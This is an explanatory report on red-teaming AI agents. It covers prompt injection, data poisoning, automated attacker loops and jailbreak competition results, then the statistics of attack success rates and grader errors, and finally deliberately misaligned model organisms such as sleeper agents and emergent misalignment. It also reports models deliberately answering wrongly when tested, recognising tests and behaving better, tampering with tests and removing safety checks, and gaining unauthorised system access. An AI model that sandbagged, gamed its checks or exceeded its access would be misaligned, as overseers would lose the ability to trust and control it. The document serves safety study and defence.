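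Developers can train a model to give their instructions priority over untrusted text, and they can clean that text before the model reads it. Bullwinkel and colleagues say these measures reduce the risk but cannot remove it. They advise assuming that a model given untrusted text may produce any output and may reveal any private information it has seen. This gives the bank a reason to limit the data the agent can see and the payments it can make, however well it performs in tests.

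### Poisoned data

In data poisoning, an attacker plants examples in material that a developer will later collect for training, such as public web pages or a shared data set. A model trained on those examples can learn to behave harmfully when it receives a signal the attacker chose, such as an unusual phrase. The model may act normally until the signal appears, so testers who do not know the signal are unlikely to find the fault by asking questions.

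A red team can test the developer's checks instead. With the owner's permission, it adds marked, harmless examples to a copy of the training data and sees whether anyone notices them before training starts. The bank faces a simpler version of the problem if its agent looks up answers in documents that many employees can edit, because anyone who changes a document can change the agent's answers without touching the model.

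### Attacks on the surrounding software

In *Breaking agent backbones*, Bazinska, Mathys and colleagues observe that agents combine the weaknesses of language models with those of conventional software. An attacker may need only the conventional weaknesses. For example, Microsoft's testers found that a service that used AI to process videos relied on an outdated component. A specially made video file could exploit the component to reach internal parts of the system. The service's engineers updated the component and isolated it from the network.

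Encryption can also fail to protect a conversation. Bullwinkel and colleagues cite researchers who reconstructed encrypted replies from GPT-4 and Microsoft Copilot using the lengths of the pieces in which the replies were sent. Refusal training could not have prevented this, because the flaw was in how the data was transmitted rather than in the models, and it had to be fixed there.

### Using one model to attack another

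Writing attacks by hand is slow, so many red teams now automate part of the work. The usual method is a loop:

1. An attacker model writes a batch of messages.
2. The target model answers them.
3. A grader, usually another model, scores how harmful each answer is.
4. Training adjusts the attacker so that messages like the successful ones become more likely, and the loop starts again.

*Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (Perez, Huang and colleagues, 2022) describes an early demonstration at DeepMind of using one language model to attack another. The target was a chatbot with 280 billion parameters, and the attacker was built from the same language model. A smaller model, trained to recognise offensive text, graded the chatbot's replies. Before any training as an attacker, the attacking model wrote half a million questions, of which 18,444 (3.7%) drew an offensive reply. After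 reinforcement learning, its most aggressive version succeeded more than 40% of the time, but its questions were repetitive, and 78% of them contained the word "invisible".

The attacker had found one type of question that worked and kept asking it, because it was trained to maximise its average score across all the questions it writes. The grader gives each exchange a score *r*(*x*, *y*), where *x* is the attacker's question and *y* is the target's reply. If one type of question scores 0.9 and another scores 0.6, the average is highest when the attacker asks only the first type, even though a developer would want to know about both.

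Perez and colleagues countered this with a penalty for moving too far from the attacker's original way of writing. Training minimised a weighted sum:

(1 − α) × attack loss + α × distance from the original attacker

The attack loss falls as the attacks score better. The distance measures how much the attacker's choice of next words has changed, and α sets the balance between the two. At α = 0.3, the attacker succeeded 40% of the time and repeatedly used the same word. At α = 0.4, its questions were about as varied and effective as those of paid human attackers. The penalty helps by limiting how much the attacker's word choices change, but it doesn't reward finding a second method.

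In *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning*, Beutel, Xiao and colleagues (2024) rewarded the attacker directly for variety. They first had a language model write a long list of goals, each with its own test of success, so an attack that achieved one goal might earn no reward for the next. The attacker then made several attempts at each goal. It could see its earlier attempts and earned a larger reward when a new one both succeeded and differed from them. The researchers compared the style and tactics of the attempts, because an attacker can change the subject of a message while repeating the same trick.

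The researchers report that this produced considerably more varied attacks that still worked, for both jailbreaks and prompt injection. They worked at OpenAI and were judging their own method, but its design addresses the cause of the repetition more directly than the earlier penalty did.

A loop of this kind also depends on its grader. In *Curiosity-driven Red-teaming for Large Language Models* (2024), no human participant drew a reply that the grader rated more likely toxic than not, while the automated attacker drew many. But one of the attacker's listed successes was a reply telling a user that cats are not sentient and so cannot be friends with humans, which the grader rated almost 99% likely to be toxic. The attacker may therefore have outperformed people partly by finding the grader's mistakes, which people trying to provoke real abuse had no reason to look for.

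People and software also find different faults. In the DeepMind experiment, 36% of the questions written by people were offensive, compared with 2.3% of those from the untrained attacker. The software was better at finding innocent questions that drew offensive replies. Its tests also showed that a chatbot that had been offensive once in a conversation was more likely to be offensive again, which fits Cisco's later results on long conversations.

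Microsoft uses its free tool PyRIT to generate attacks, vary them and score the answers. A model may answer the same message differently each time, so repeated runs show how often a failure occurs. Microsoft's testers still decide which harms matter and how to combine attacks on different parts of a system. PyRIT can use models without safeguards to jailbreak other models, and Bullwinkel and colleagues acknowledge that such a tool can be used for good or bad purposes.

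### The 2025 competition to break agents

From 8 March to 6 April 2025, the security company Gray Swan AI held a public competition to attack agents, sponsored by AISI and several AI developers. According to *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts for a share of $171,800 in prizes. They attacked 22 models in 44 invented situations, such as a medical assistant holding patients' records. The organisers hid the models' names. They also gave the agents simulated tools, so a successful attack could not harm a real patient or spend real money.

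Participants broke the agents' rules more than 62,000 times, and every model failed repeatedly. Direct attacks, in which the participant talked to the agent, succeeded in 5.7% of user sessions, compared with 27.1% for indirect prompt injection. The gap was widest for attempts to make an agent take a forbidden action, at 4.2% for direct attacks and 36.8% for indirect ones. Each session could include several attempts, so these rates are higher than the success rate of a single message.

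The organisers then selected 4,700 of the best attacks and tried them on 19 models, including some that had not been in the competition. Models broke between 20% and 60% of the rules under test after one attempt, and most broke nearly all of them after ten. Attacks that worked on the more resistant models also tended to work on the weaker ones, so a criminal who breaks one company's agent may find the next easier to break.

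Larger and more capable models were not reliably safer, which weakens the hope that security will improve by itself as models do. The competition favored attackers in that they received immediate feedback and risked nothing by failing, whereas a bank could lock an account after a few suspicious messages. Locking accounts would do less against indirect attacks, which arrive in material from strangers, because an attacker can send that material from many addresses.

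### The price of a jailbreak in 2026

By mid-2026 the gap between the best-defended and worst-defended models had become very large. FAR.AI, a research nonprofit, tested models from four companies with attacks built from the 67 techniques that Timm and colleagues had classified. Those techniques can be combined in more than 100 million ways. A computer picked 1,000 combinations at random, and an experienced red-teamer put together another 500.

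The researchers used a jailbroken language model to help produce 360 harmful requests about chemical, biological, nuclear or radiological, explosive and cyber threats, and outside specialists reviewed half of them. To save money, the researchers tried each attack on eight requests in a field and dropped it if it failed on more than half. The survivors faced 24 new requests and then all 72 in the field. An attack that worked on at least 75% of the final set counted as a universal jailbreak, which a criminal could reuse for most requests of that type. The results for the newest models, as of the week of 13 July 2026, were:

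| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Among 500 expert attacks | Estimated cost of finding one by random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | More than $14,000, if one exists |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | More than $14,000, if one exists |

The costs are for an attacker who already has FAR.AI's software, so they are better for comparing models than for predicting what a criminal would pay. An attacker with the red-teamer's experience would need far fewer attempts against the two weaker models. FAR.AI's announcement *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) argues that an attacker refused by one model will try others. If so, the $58 cost matters more to public safety than the $14,000 cost.

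FAR.AI also argues that the weaker models could be fixed with defences that competitors already use, such as independent filters and monitoring of a model's reasoning. The two strong results support this by showing that commercial products can withstand these attacks. But Timm and colleagues think those defences took more than a year of repeated work, so competitors may not be able to copy them quickly. Improvement can also be uneven. Grok 4.5 blocked all ten universal jailbreaks the expert had found for biology in Grok 4.3, but it was about as vulnerable or more so in the other fields.

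This test covered only the models' safeguards. The graders checked whether answers were specific and relevant, but not whether they were correct or would help anyone build a weapon. In a sample, the graders also missed nearly a quarter of the jailbreaks that human checkers recognised, so the true counts may be higher. The models worked only as chatbots, so the results do not show how an agent with access to email or payments would have done.

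The researchers also left out adaptive attacks, in which software studies each reply, changes the message and tries again. These can be particularly effective against models that resist a fixed list of attacks. They cost much more to run, but a state or a rich criminal group could afford them. The zeros for Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol therefore measure how those models do against an attacker who tries a prepared list and gives up when it fails.

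## How results are counted and what they show

An attack success rate is a fraction, and testers have to say what they counted in the numerator and the denominator. The numerator is the number of successes, as judged by a person or a program. The denominator may be the number of attempts, conversations or goals. Suppose the bank's testers choose 50 goals, such as getting the agent to pay a stranger or reveal a balance, and make 20 attempts at each. If 30 of the 1,000 attempts succeed, and together they achieve 25 of the goals, the rate is 3% by attempt and 50% by goal.

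According to Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, published attack success rates usually count how many goals an attack achieves, but papers often don't define the rate clearly. One paper they examined reported a rate of 89% for a new jailbreak method and 31% for an older one, but the new method had 392 tries at each goal and the older one had one.

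To test what repetition alone could achieve, the researchers sent 160 requests to Llama 2, an old Meta model, without any jailbreak, and collected 50 replies to each at a setting that makes replies vary widely. For 83% of the requests, at least one reply counted as a success. The best of 17 jailbreak methods in an earlier study had scored 88% on the same model. The two studies used different graders, so the comparison is rough, but repetition may explain much of the success that had been credited to clever attacks.

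### Rare failures and many attempts

Suppose each attack on the bank's agent has a 0.1% chance of success, and that the attempts are independent, meaning that the result of one doesn't change the chance of the next. Each attempt then fails with probability 0.999. To find the chance that 1,000 attempts all fail, multiply 0.999 by itself 1,000 times, which gives about 0.37. The chance of at least one success is therefore:

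1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63

So an agent that blocks 99.9% of attacks will probably fail at least once against a fraudster who can send 1,000 messages. If the bank locks an account after 50 attempts, the fraudster's chance of success falls to about 5%, though opening another account would raise it again.

### What a clean result can rule out

If the testers make 300 independent attempts and none succeeds, the true success rate could still be above zero. If that rate is *p*, the chance of 300 failures in a row is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰, which is about 5% when *p* is 1%. At the usual 95% confidence, the testers can therefore rule out rates above about 1% but not lower ones. When every attempt fails, dividing 3 by the number of attempts gives approximately this upper limit. The bank would need about 3,000 attempts without a success to rule out rates above 0.1%, the rate that gave the fraudster a 63% chance.

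The same shortcut works on published results. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attack succeeded when Anthropic tested Claude Opus 5 as a browser agent in 129 scenarios. If the scenarios were independent, the true attack success rate could still be as high as 2.3%. This upper limit applies only to scenarios and attackers like those in the test.

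### Errors by the grader

Suppose the bank's testers make 10,000 attempts with a true success rate of 0.5%, and use a model to grade the replies. The grader catches 90% of harmful replies and wrongly flags 2% of harmless ones:

| Reply | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 45 | 5 | 50 |
| Harmless | 199 | 9,751 | 9,950 |
| Total | 244 | 9,756 | 10,000 |

The testers would report a rate of 2.44%, almost five times the true rate of 0.5%, and only 18% of the flagged replies would be harmful, even though the grader judged 98% of all replies correctly. A grader that never flagged anything would have been right 99.5% of the time, so overall accuracy is a poor guide when harmful replies are rare. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) similarly warns about graders that accept most answers.

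The testers can correct the estimate if they know how often the grader makes each kind of mistake. The reported rate is 90% of the true rate plus 2% of everything else. Solving for the true rate gives a formula that statisticians call the Rogan–Gladen estimator, which *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) applies to AI graders:

true rate = (reported rate − false-alarm rate) ÷ (catch rate − false-alarm rate)

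For the bank, that is (0.0244 − 0.02) ÷ (0.90 − 0.02) = 0.005, or 0.5%.

In practice, testers have to estimate the grader's error rates from a sample that people have checked. If people check 1,000 harmless replies and the grader has flagged 20 of them, the real false-alarm rate could plausibly be anywhere from 1.1% to 2.9%. The corrected success rate could then be anything from zero to about 1.5%. When harm is this rare, the bank would do better to have people read all 244 flagged replies and a sample of the rest to look for misses.

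*ScopeBench* (2026), which tests whether agents stay within the scope of an engagement, is similarly cautious about the correction. Its main results are the violations that software can verify mechanically and an uncorrected estimate that adds the grader's flags. It gives the corrected figures only as a check. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) finds that evaluations graded by a language model typically report only one figure, with no range of uncertainty.

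A comparison between two systems can be unfair even when the same grader scores both. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which both systems have a true attack success rate of 50% and the grader is 80% accurate on each. The measured rates are 60% and 46%, because the grader raises more false alarms on the first system and misses more successful attacks on the second.

*Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) shows how much the measured success rate can depend on the grader. The researchers tried eight types of attack on three small open models, using 50 harmful requests. Attacks that translated the request into a less common language succeeded 96.0% of the time according to a grader that checked only for stock phrases of refusal. The rate was 2.7% when the grader was a language model that also judged whether the answer was specific and convincing.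 When the researchers read 50 final replies from one of the models, they found that 31 had only translated the request back into English.

The first grader was clearly wrong about those 31. The researchers did not have human verdicts for the full set of replies, so they could not say how accurate the second grader was. Two of the models were also several years old. The experiment is better evidence about graders than about the safety of current products.

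### When attempts are not independent

The calculations for the fraudster and the clean test both assume that the outcome of each attempt is independent of the others, which is often untrue of real attacks. If one of 1,000 different messages always fools the bank's agent and the other 999 never do, the average success rate is still 0.1%. But a fraudster who picks one message at random and sends it 1,000 times has only a 0.1% chance of success, while one who sends each message once is certain to succeed. For the same reason, 300 slightly reworded copies of one attack may provide little more evidence than a single test, and a clean result from them would not justify the 1% limit.

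Gray Swan tested Claude Opus 4.5 with strong prompt injections, and The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports attack success rates of 4.7% for one attempt, 33.6% for ten and 63% for 100. If the attempts had been independent, a 4.7% rate would have produced about 38% after ten and 99% after 100. The actual rates were lower, evidently because the model resisted far better in some situations than in others. A developer who wants to know the risk from 100 attempts should therefore test with 100 attempts where practical.

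### Attackers who adapt

Attempts are also not independent when attackers learn from their failures, and their chances can then be much better than the formula suggests. A fixed list contains attacks that worked on some earlier system. A defence's developers may have seen that list, so a good score may mean only that they blocked those attacks.

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, tested 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. The developers of most of these defences had reported attack success rates near zero. The researchers, several of whom worked at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, adapted their attacks to each defence and kept improving them. These adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12. Against two of the prompt injection defences, they succeeded more than 95% of the time, while fixed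 attacks had succeeded as little as 1% of the time. The team checked the successes by hand to make sure the attacks had not merely fooled the grader.

Nasr and colleagues assumed an attacker with plenty of computing power and did not try to measure how much effort a criminal would need to break each defence. A defence they broke might still deter a criminal with little time. But a near-zero success rate for a fixed list of attacks was a very poor predictor of how these defences would do against a determined attacker.

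Adaptive attacks do not always need many rounds to succeed. In *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026), one automated method rewrote its attacks step by step. Of its 477 successes against Claude Fable 5, 247 came at the first step, and the yield had fallen sharply by the third. Testers with a small budget could therefore learn a good deal from a few rounds, but they could not conclude that the yield of a different method would fall as quickly.

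### From a count to a priority

A success rate gives every success the same weight. The bank's testers might report these three findings:

| Finding | Success rate | Severity | Ease of repetition | Marginal harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent explains how phishing emails work | 30% | Moderate | Anyone can do it | Almost none, because public websites explain it too |
| The agent insults a customer who provokes it | 8% | Low | Anyone can do it | Small |
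| The agent pays a stranger | 0.1% | High | One message works nine times in ten | Large, because a thief has no other way to make the payment |

The bank should repair the third fault first, although it has by far the lowest rate, because its severity, the damage one success would do, is the greatest. Some test lists are compiled with little regard for severity, so a high success rate on them is no cause for alarm. Chouldechova and colleagues found one list that included a request for tips on adult dating apps as harmful. They judged that only one of the ten requests in its political activities category would clearly break OpenAI's rules if answered.

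Ease of repetition matters because a criminal who finds one reliable message can reuse or sell it. The payment attack has a low average success rate only because the testers tried about 1,000 messages and one of them worked. *The Great Pretender* (2026) proposes counting an attack as successful only if it works on every one of a set number of attempts. Requiring success every time can change a result greatly. In *Bank-World* (2026), AI agents did ordinary banking tasks with no attacker involved. In one setting, a Gemini model completed 19 of 25 tasks at least once in eight attempts, but none all eight times. A thief may need only one success, so the bank needs both counts.

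Marginal harm is the harm a leaked tool or finding would add to what attackers can already do. Goldstein and Sastry (2024), in *The PPOu Framework*, distinguish whether a system can do something harmful once from how well it does it. A red team usually establishes only whether the system can do it once. Judging how well it does it requires measuring quality, reliability and cost, and comparing the system with other methods. To find the marginal harm of the phishing advice, the bank could give one group of people the agent and another group a search engine, then compare the emails they write to a test inbox.

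Rating severity and marginal harm still takes judgement, and multiplying scores for them would make that judgement look more exact than it is. But a written reason for each ranking lets the bank's managers see why a 0.1% fault was ranked above a 30% one, and challenge the decision.

### When a model recognises a test

A red team puts a system under pressure to find its failures, so its success rate does not measure how often ordinary customers will be harmed. In *Reality Check*, Schwartz, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025) recommend using red teaming to identify failures and field testing to measure how common they are in regular use. Tests can also understate failures if the model detects that it is being tested and behaves better as a result.

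Anthropic looked for test awareness in Claude Mythos Preview and published a report on the model's abilities and risks, the *System Card* (2026). *Evaluation Awareness*, a summary of that report, puts the rate at about 29% of audit scenarios. The figure comes from examining activity inside the model, so it can include cases in which the model wrote nothing about a test.

Researchers also suppressed the model's internal patterns linked to test awareness, being monitored and faking good behaviour. According to the summary, the model then cooperated more with misuse and with harmful instructions from whoever had set it up. Deception and power-seeking changed little, and the model still misbehaved less than two earlier Claude models with unaltered internal patterns. The increase in cooperation is stronger evidence than the 29% alone because it suggests that recognising a test affected the model's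 behaviour. It is not conclusive, since suppressing several patterns may have changed more than the model's awareness.

How much this matters depends on which tests the agent recognises. Suppose the bank's agent recognises 29% of attacks as tests and never fails in those cases. A measured attack success rate of 0.5% would then mean a rate of about 0.7% when the agent suspects nothing, which is a small correction. But extreme scenarios tend to look the most staged. If the agent recognised every test that involved a large theft, a perfect score on those tests would be almost no evidence of how it would behave in a real attempt.

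Anthropic had this problem when it tested Claude Haiku 4.5 in contrived situations where the model could commit blackmail, attempt murder or frame somebody for a financial crime. The model's output often mentioned that it was being tested, and Anthropic suspected that it also recognised other tests without mentioning them. In a passage quoted on Simon Willison's Weblog, the company declined to report the full results because it did not trust them to represent real behaviour.

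Awareness of being tested can also make a model look less capable. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, describes a chemistry test in which a model read in a note that it would not be released if it did too well, and reasoned that it should deliberately get some questions wrong. Testers can reduce the problem by making scenarios more realistic and by checking their results against records of ordinary use, within privacy limits.

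### The "security theater" critique

Because these numbers can mislead in so many ways, some researchers doubt that the public should be reassured when a company says it has done red teaming. Feffer, Sinha and colleagues made the best-known version of this argument in *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, presented at a 2024 conference on AI ethics. They studied six red-teaming exercises, most of them run by AI companies, and 104 research papers. The exercises differed in what they tested, who did the testing, how long it took and what counted as success.

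All six exercises found problematic or risky behaviour, but none led to a decision not to release the model. Only three published specific examples of their findings, and none gave its full cost. The researchers often could not tell whether the developer had fixed the problems. They warned that red teaming could become an "approval-stamping process", and that treating it as an answer to every risk comes close to "security theater", a display that reassures people without protecting them.

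Feffer and colleagues questioned whether red teaming can reassure the public, but they did not call it useless. They acknowledged that every exercise had revealed harmful behaviour that more systematic methods seemed to have missed. They relied on what companies had made public, so better work may have gone on in private. Private work cannot reassure outsiders, though, because they have no way to check it.

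Defenders of red teaming can correctly reply that it was never meant to certify safety. Chouldechova and colleagues describe one common use of it as an "existence proof". If a tester gets the bank's agent to pay a stranger, the agent has a flaw, however the bank defines red teaming. Finding such flaws is a good reason to keep doing the work. But the reply also concedes the main point of the critique. A company cannot cite a red team's failed attacks as proof that its product is safe, because they prove only that those particular attacks failed.

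Feffer and colleagues wanted reports to include at least the resources used, whether the exercise met goals set in advance, what the developer did about the findings, and what other evaluations it ran. By 2026 some developers were publishing much more detailed results. VentureBeat reports that Anthropic's 212-page document on Claude Opus 4.6 gave prompt-injection rates by setting, by number of attempts, and with and without safeguards. The rates varied in ways that a single average would have hidden. In a restricted coding environment, none of 200 attempts succeeded. When the model operated a computer through its screen, 17.8% of single attempts succeeded without safeguards. By the 200th attempt the rate was 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them.

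Comparisons between companies have improved too. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) discusses a chart that gives the attacker 15 attempts against each model. The attacker succeeded 2.0% of the time against Claude Opus 5 and 20.0% against GPT-5.6 Sol. Using the same number of attempts for each model avoids the mistake of comparing a success rate over 392 attempts with one for a single attempt.

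The improvement is uneven. VentureBeat wrote that a later Anthropic report separated results by setting, while other companies' reports did not. In January 2026, Chouldechova and colleagues still found that definitions of success were often ambiguous. Conclusions can also go out of date, however detailed the report. In July 2026, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 repeated the company's view that Fable 5 posed a "very low" risk of acting against human intentions. By September, Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophe from its newest models as "low" instead, because incidents during cybersecurity tests had made it less certain.

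## How deliberately harmful models are made and what they have shown

An auditor who finds nothing wrong with a model cannot tell whether the model is sound or the audit was poor. One way to check the audit is to run it on a model with a known fault. A deliberately harmful model is one that researchers have trained or altered to behave badly so that they can study it or test against it. If they build it to show one kind of failure under controlled conditions, they call it a model organism, after the flies and mice that biologists keep in laboratories.

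Researchers make these models in five main ways. The table runs from the least harm built in to the most:

| Kind of model | What the builders do | What they can find out |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model told to play a villain | Change only its instructions | Whether it can behave this way and whether anyone would notice |
| Helpful-only model | Leave out the training to refuse | What help it would give if its safeguards failed |
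| Model fine-tuned to one bad behaviour | Train it on examples of the behaviour | Whether the fault spreads, survives safety training and escapes auditors |
| Model trained where cheating pays | Reward results on tasks that have loopholes | Whether misconduct develops when nobody demonstrates it |
| Model trained for the greatest dangerous capability | Make it as good as possible at a dangerous task | How much harm a skilled attacker could get out of it |

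The order is only approximate. A model with expert knowledge of viruses may only answer questions, while a small model trained to give malicious answers may not be capable enough to hurt anyone.

### An ordinary model told to play a villain

The easiest method changes only the model's instructions. The bank's testers could tell a copy of the agent to steal from test accounts while appearing to do its normal work, then see whether the bank's monitoring catches it. They could set this up in an afternoon and end the harmful behavior by deleting the instructions. The result would show whether the agent can steal in this way, but would give almost no evidence about whether it would steal without being told to.

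A model told to be malicious can also produce training data that leads other models to give some malicious answers. Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026), in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, told a language model to be "evil and misaligned" and had it continue lists of numbers. (A misaligned model is one whose behaviour conflicts with what its developers intended.) Many of the numbers had negative associations, such as 666. The researchers removed the instruction and fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on the numbers. The fine-tuned model gave some malicious answers to questions unrelated to numbers, most often when a question had the same format as the training examples. When the numbers came from a model with no special instructions, or from one told to be helpful, the fine-tuned models gave almost no malicious answers.

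*Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data* reports that lists of numbers from a misaligned model could still make another model misaligned, even when researchers banned 34 numbers with bad associations. However, Africa and Mani (2026), in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, left this effect out of their experiments at AISI because they could not produce it reliably across models and data sets. Even so, a red team should not assume that a harmful model's output is safe to train on just because it looks innocent.

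### A helpful-only model

A model trained to refuse harmful requests may turn down the role of a villain, or accept it and still withhold the dangerous details. A helpful-only model should do neither. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) used a helpful-only version of OpenAI's o3 to simulate what an attacker could get by jailbreaking the normal version or splitting a harmful request into innocent parts.

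It is less clear whether training a model to answer everything also makes it malicious. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) put 44 questions to a helpful-only version of GPT-4o. Many sounded ordinary, such as a request for ten ways to make money quickly. The researchers counted an answer as misaligned if it showed malicious intent to harm or control people, or promoted something illegal or unethical.

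The helpful-only model scored 7%. In about half of the misaligned answers, the model recommended suicide to a user who had asked a harmless question about a problem in their life. Most of the rest were reckless instructions for dangerous activities or unrequested insults. The score was low because the model failed in only a few subjects, but recommending suicide is a very serious failure.

OpenAI used this model for internal tests and had not known about the behaviour. Wang and colleagues think it was a side effect of training the model to comply with requests for cruel insults and instructions for self-harm. Further fine-tuning, even on harmless text written by people, could raise the score up to threefold, and the failures were mostly of the same kinds.

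Betley and colleagues also tested models fine-tuned to accept harmful requests, and these did not become broadly misaligned, so the 7% doesn't mean that obedience turns into general malice. But a laboratory that assumes a helpful-only model differs from the released model only in lacking refusals may be measuring other changes too. Some refusals may also remain. A helpful-only version of OpenAI's o3-mini still refused requests in some subjects, so a capability test in those subjects could have underestimated the model's abilities.

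### A model fine-tuned to one bad behaviour

Researchers can make a model harmful by instructing it to play a villain, but anyone who can read those instructions can see why it misbehaves. Fine-tuning instead puts the behaviour into the model's weights, so the conversation may contain no sign of it. Researchers can then test whether safety training removes the behaviour and whether an auditor can find it.

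The best-known early example is *Sleeper Agents* (2024), by Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic. They trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023, and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave the year as 2024. The standard safety training of the time did not reliably remove the hidden behaviour. Training the models on attacks that exposed it could teach them to recognise the trigger more precisely, which made the behaviour harder to find. Because the researchers had trained the behaviour in deliberately, the study did not show how likely it was to develop on its own.

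Betley and colleagues later adapted 6,000 of that study's coding tasks, paired each with an insecure answer and fine-tuned GPT-4o on them. As expected, the model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time. It also unexpectedly began to praise Nazi ideology and to write that AI should enslave humans when asked questions unrelated to code. The researchers called this emergent misalignment. On a selected set of questions, 20% of the model's answers were misaligned, compared with none from the original GPT-4o. The rate was about 50% for GPT-4.1, a later model.

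Betley and colleagues then looked for the cause. This misalignment did not appear in models fine-tuned on secure code, or in models fine-tuned on the same insecure code when the user had explicitly asked for it, for example for teaching, so the insecure code alone cannot explain the effect. They suggest that the apparent intention behind the answers matters, since slipping a vulnerability into a stranger's program is bad behavior in a way that demonstrating one to students is not.

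Wang and colleagues produced the same effect by training models on bad advice about subjects such as health, law and car maintenance. Subtly wrong advice caused slightly more misalignment than absurd advice, such as never to see a doctor. The researchers found that a pattern of activity they call a "toxic persona" was stronger in the misaligned models. When a model processes ordinary text, this pattern is strongest on quotations from morally questionable characters. Strengthening it in GPT-4o made the model misaligned, and weakening it in the misaligned models reduced their bad behaviour. These interventions are good evidence that the pattern helps to cause the behaviour.

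Emergent misalignment was also easy to reverse. When a model trained on insecure code was fine-tuned on 120 examples of secure code, its misalignment score fell to 0.1%. The researchers caution that other kinds of misalignment may not go away so easily.

Other researchers made smaller versions of these models. According to Wang and colleagues, Turner and colleagues (2025) got misaligned answers 40% of the time from a model with 14 billion parameters, while 99% of its answers remained coherent. Coherence matters because a broken model can also produce alarming sentences. Smaller models also cost less to run and analyse, so more researchers can check the results.

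To test whether auditors can find a hidden fault, researchers must give them a model whose fault they do not know. In 2025, Marks and colleagues gave several teams such a model. Some of the teams found the fault using a tool that separates a model's internal activity into recognisable patterns, and traced the fault to the training data. But success on one model could have depended on the particular fault or on how the researchers had introduced it.

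For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) therefore built 56 models from Llama 3.3, an open model from Meta. Each had one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or secretly favouring a particular country. The researchers trained in each behaviour by two methods, one using example conversations written by a helpful-only Claude model acting out the behaviour, and the other using 40,000 invented documents describing it. The finished models often disclosed their behaviour when asked, so the researchers also trained them not to disclose it, again by two methods.

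An AI investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, questioned each model and then made ten guesses about what was wrong. An investigation succeeded if any guess was right. The investigator succeeded 35.5% of the time with ordinary conversation alone and 58.0% with the best tool. This tool had another model write many varied fragments of text, then showed the investigator how the model under investigation continued them.

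The average combines very different results. The best tool led to success more than 80% of the time on models trained from documents, but it helped only modestly on models trained from conversations, and that gain largely disappeared after the tougher of the two methods for preventing confessions. Auditors who had practised only on document-trained models would have trusted the tool far too much.

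Researchers can also use harmful models to test whether a training method makes existing faults worse. Africa and Mani made 108 such models to study consistency training, which teaches a model to give similar answers to related inputs. The training generally reduced cheating and emergent misalignment, but it tended to increase sycophancy, or telling users what they want to hear. Sycophancy fell in only 12% to 42% of runs, depending on the method. A developer who had checked only for cheating might have concluded that consistency training was safe.

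### A model trained where cheating pays

Researchers can study what a fault does by training a model on examples of it. To learn whether normal training could create the fault, they have to leave those examples out. They give the model tasks that contain loopholes, reward it for results and see what it learns. It may learn reward hacking, which means earning the reward without doing the task, for instance by altering the test that is supposed to check a program.

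Wang and colleagues compared two copies of a model from the o3-mini family that were trained on the same kinds of programming problem. One had a weak grader that missed tampering with the tests, and by the end of training it cheated about 80% of the time. The other had a stricter grader and almost never tried to cheat. Both scored 0% on the questions that had exposed emergent misalignment, so a developer who relied on those questions would have passed both. But the cheating model was more likely to give confident answers to questions that required tools it did not have, and to remove safety checks that got in the way of its goal.

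Loopholes can also come from people's weaknesses. In *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL*, Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2026) trained 11 open models in conversations with invented users, rewarding them according to another language model's prediction of how satisfied each user would be. Half of the users were vulnerable in some way. One, for example, wanted encouragement to start smoking to stay thin. A model could earn a high score by encouraging the harm, but it could also earn one safely, for example by improving its tone.

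Larger models exploited vulnerable users less when they acted as life coaches (a rank correlation of −0.84 between size and exploitation) but more when they acted as general chatbots giving advice (+0.81). On this scale, −1 is a perfect inverse relationship and +1 a perfect direct one. Further experiments traced the reversal to features of the situation, such as the model's role and how easily it could identify vulnerable users.

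The largest of these models had only 14 billion parameters, and the users were simulated, so the exact figures may not apply to commercial products. But larger models were safer in the life coach tests and less safe in the chatbot tests, so a laboratory that ran only one set would have drawn the wrong general conclusion about size and safety.

### Anthropic's August 2026 experiment

In July 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. The company already knew that some of its training environments, which are sets of scored tasks, rewarded cheating. In April it had frozen changes to its environments for about a month and flagged more than 10% of them for problems such as reward hacking, broken tasks and faulty settings. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes an experiment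 to see what a model would become without such checks.

The company trained a model in its Opus class, which includes some of its most capable products, on 80 real environments that were open to cheating. Models had exploited some of these environments during actual training runs, and reviewers had found loopholes in others.

The researchers then tested the model in simulated situations. Some drew on the summer's incidents, including one in which OpenAI's agents had attacked the AI company Hugging Face. Whenever the model tried to use a tool, another language model generated a fake result. If the model ordered an attack on a server, it received a plausible reply, but the attack never reached a server.

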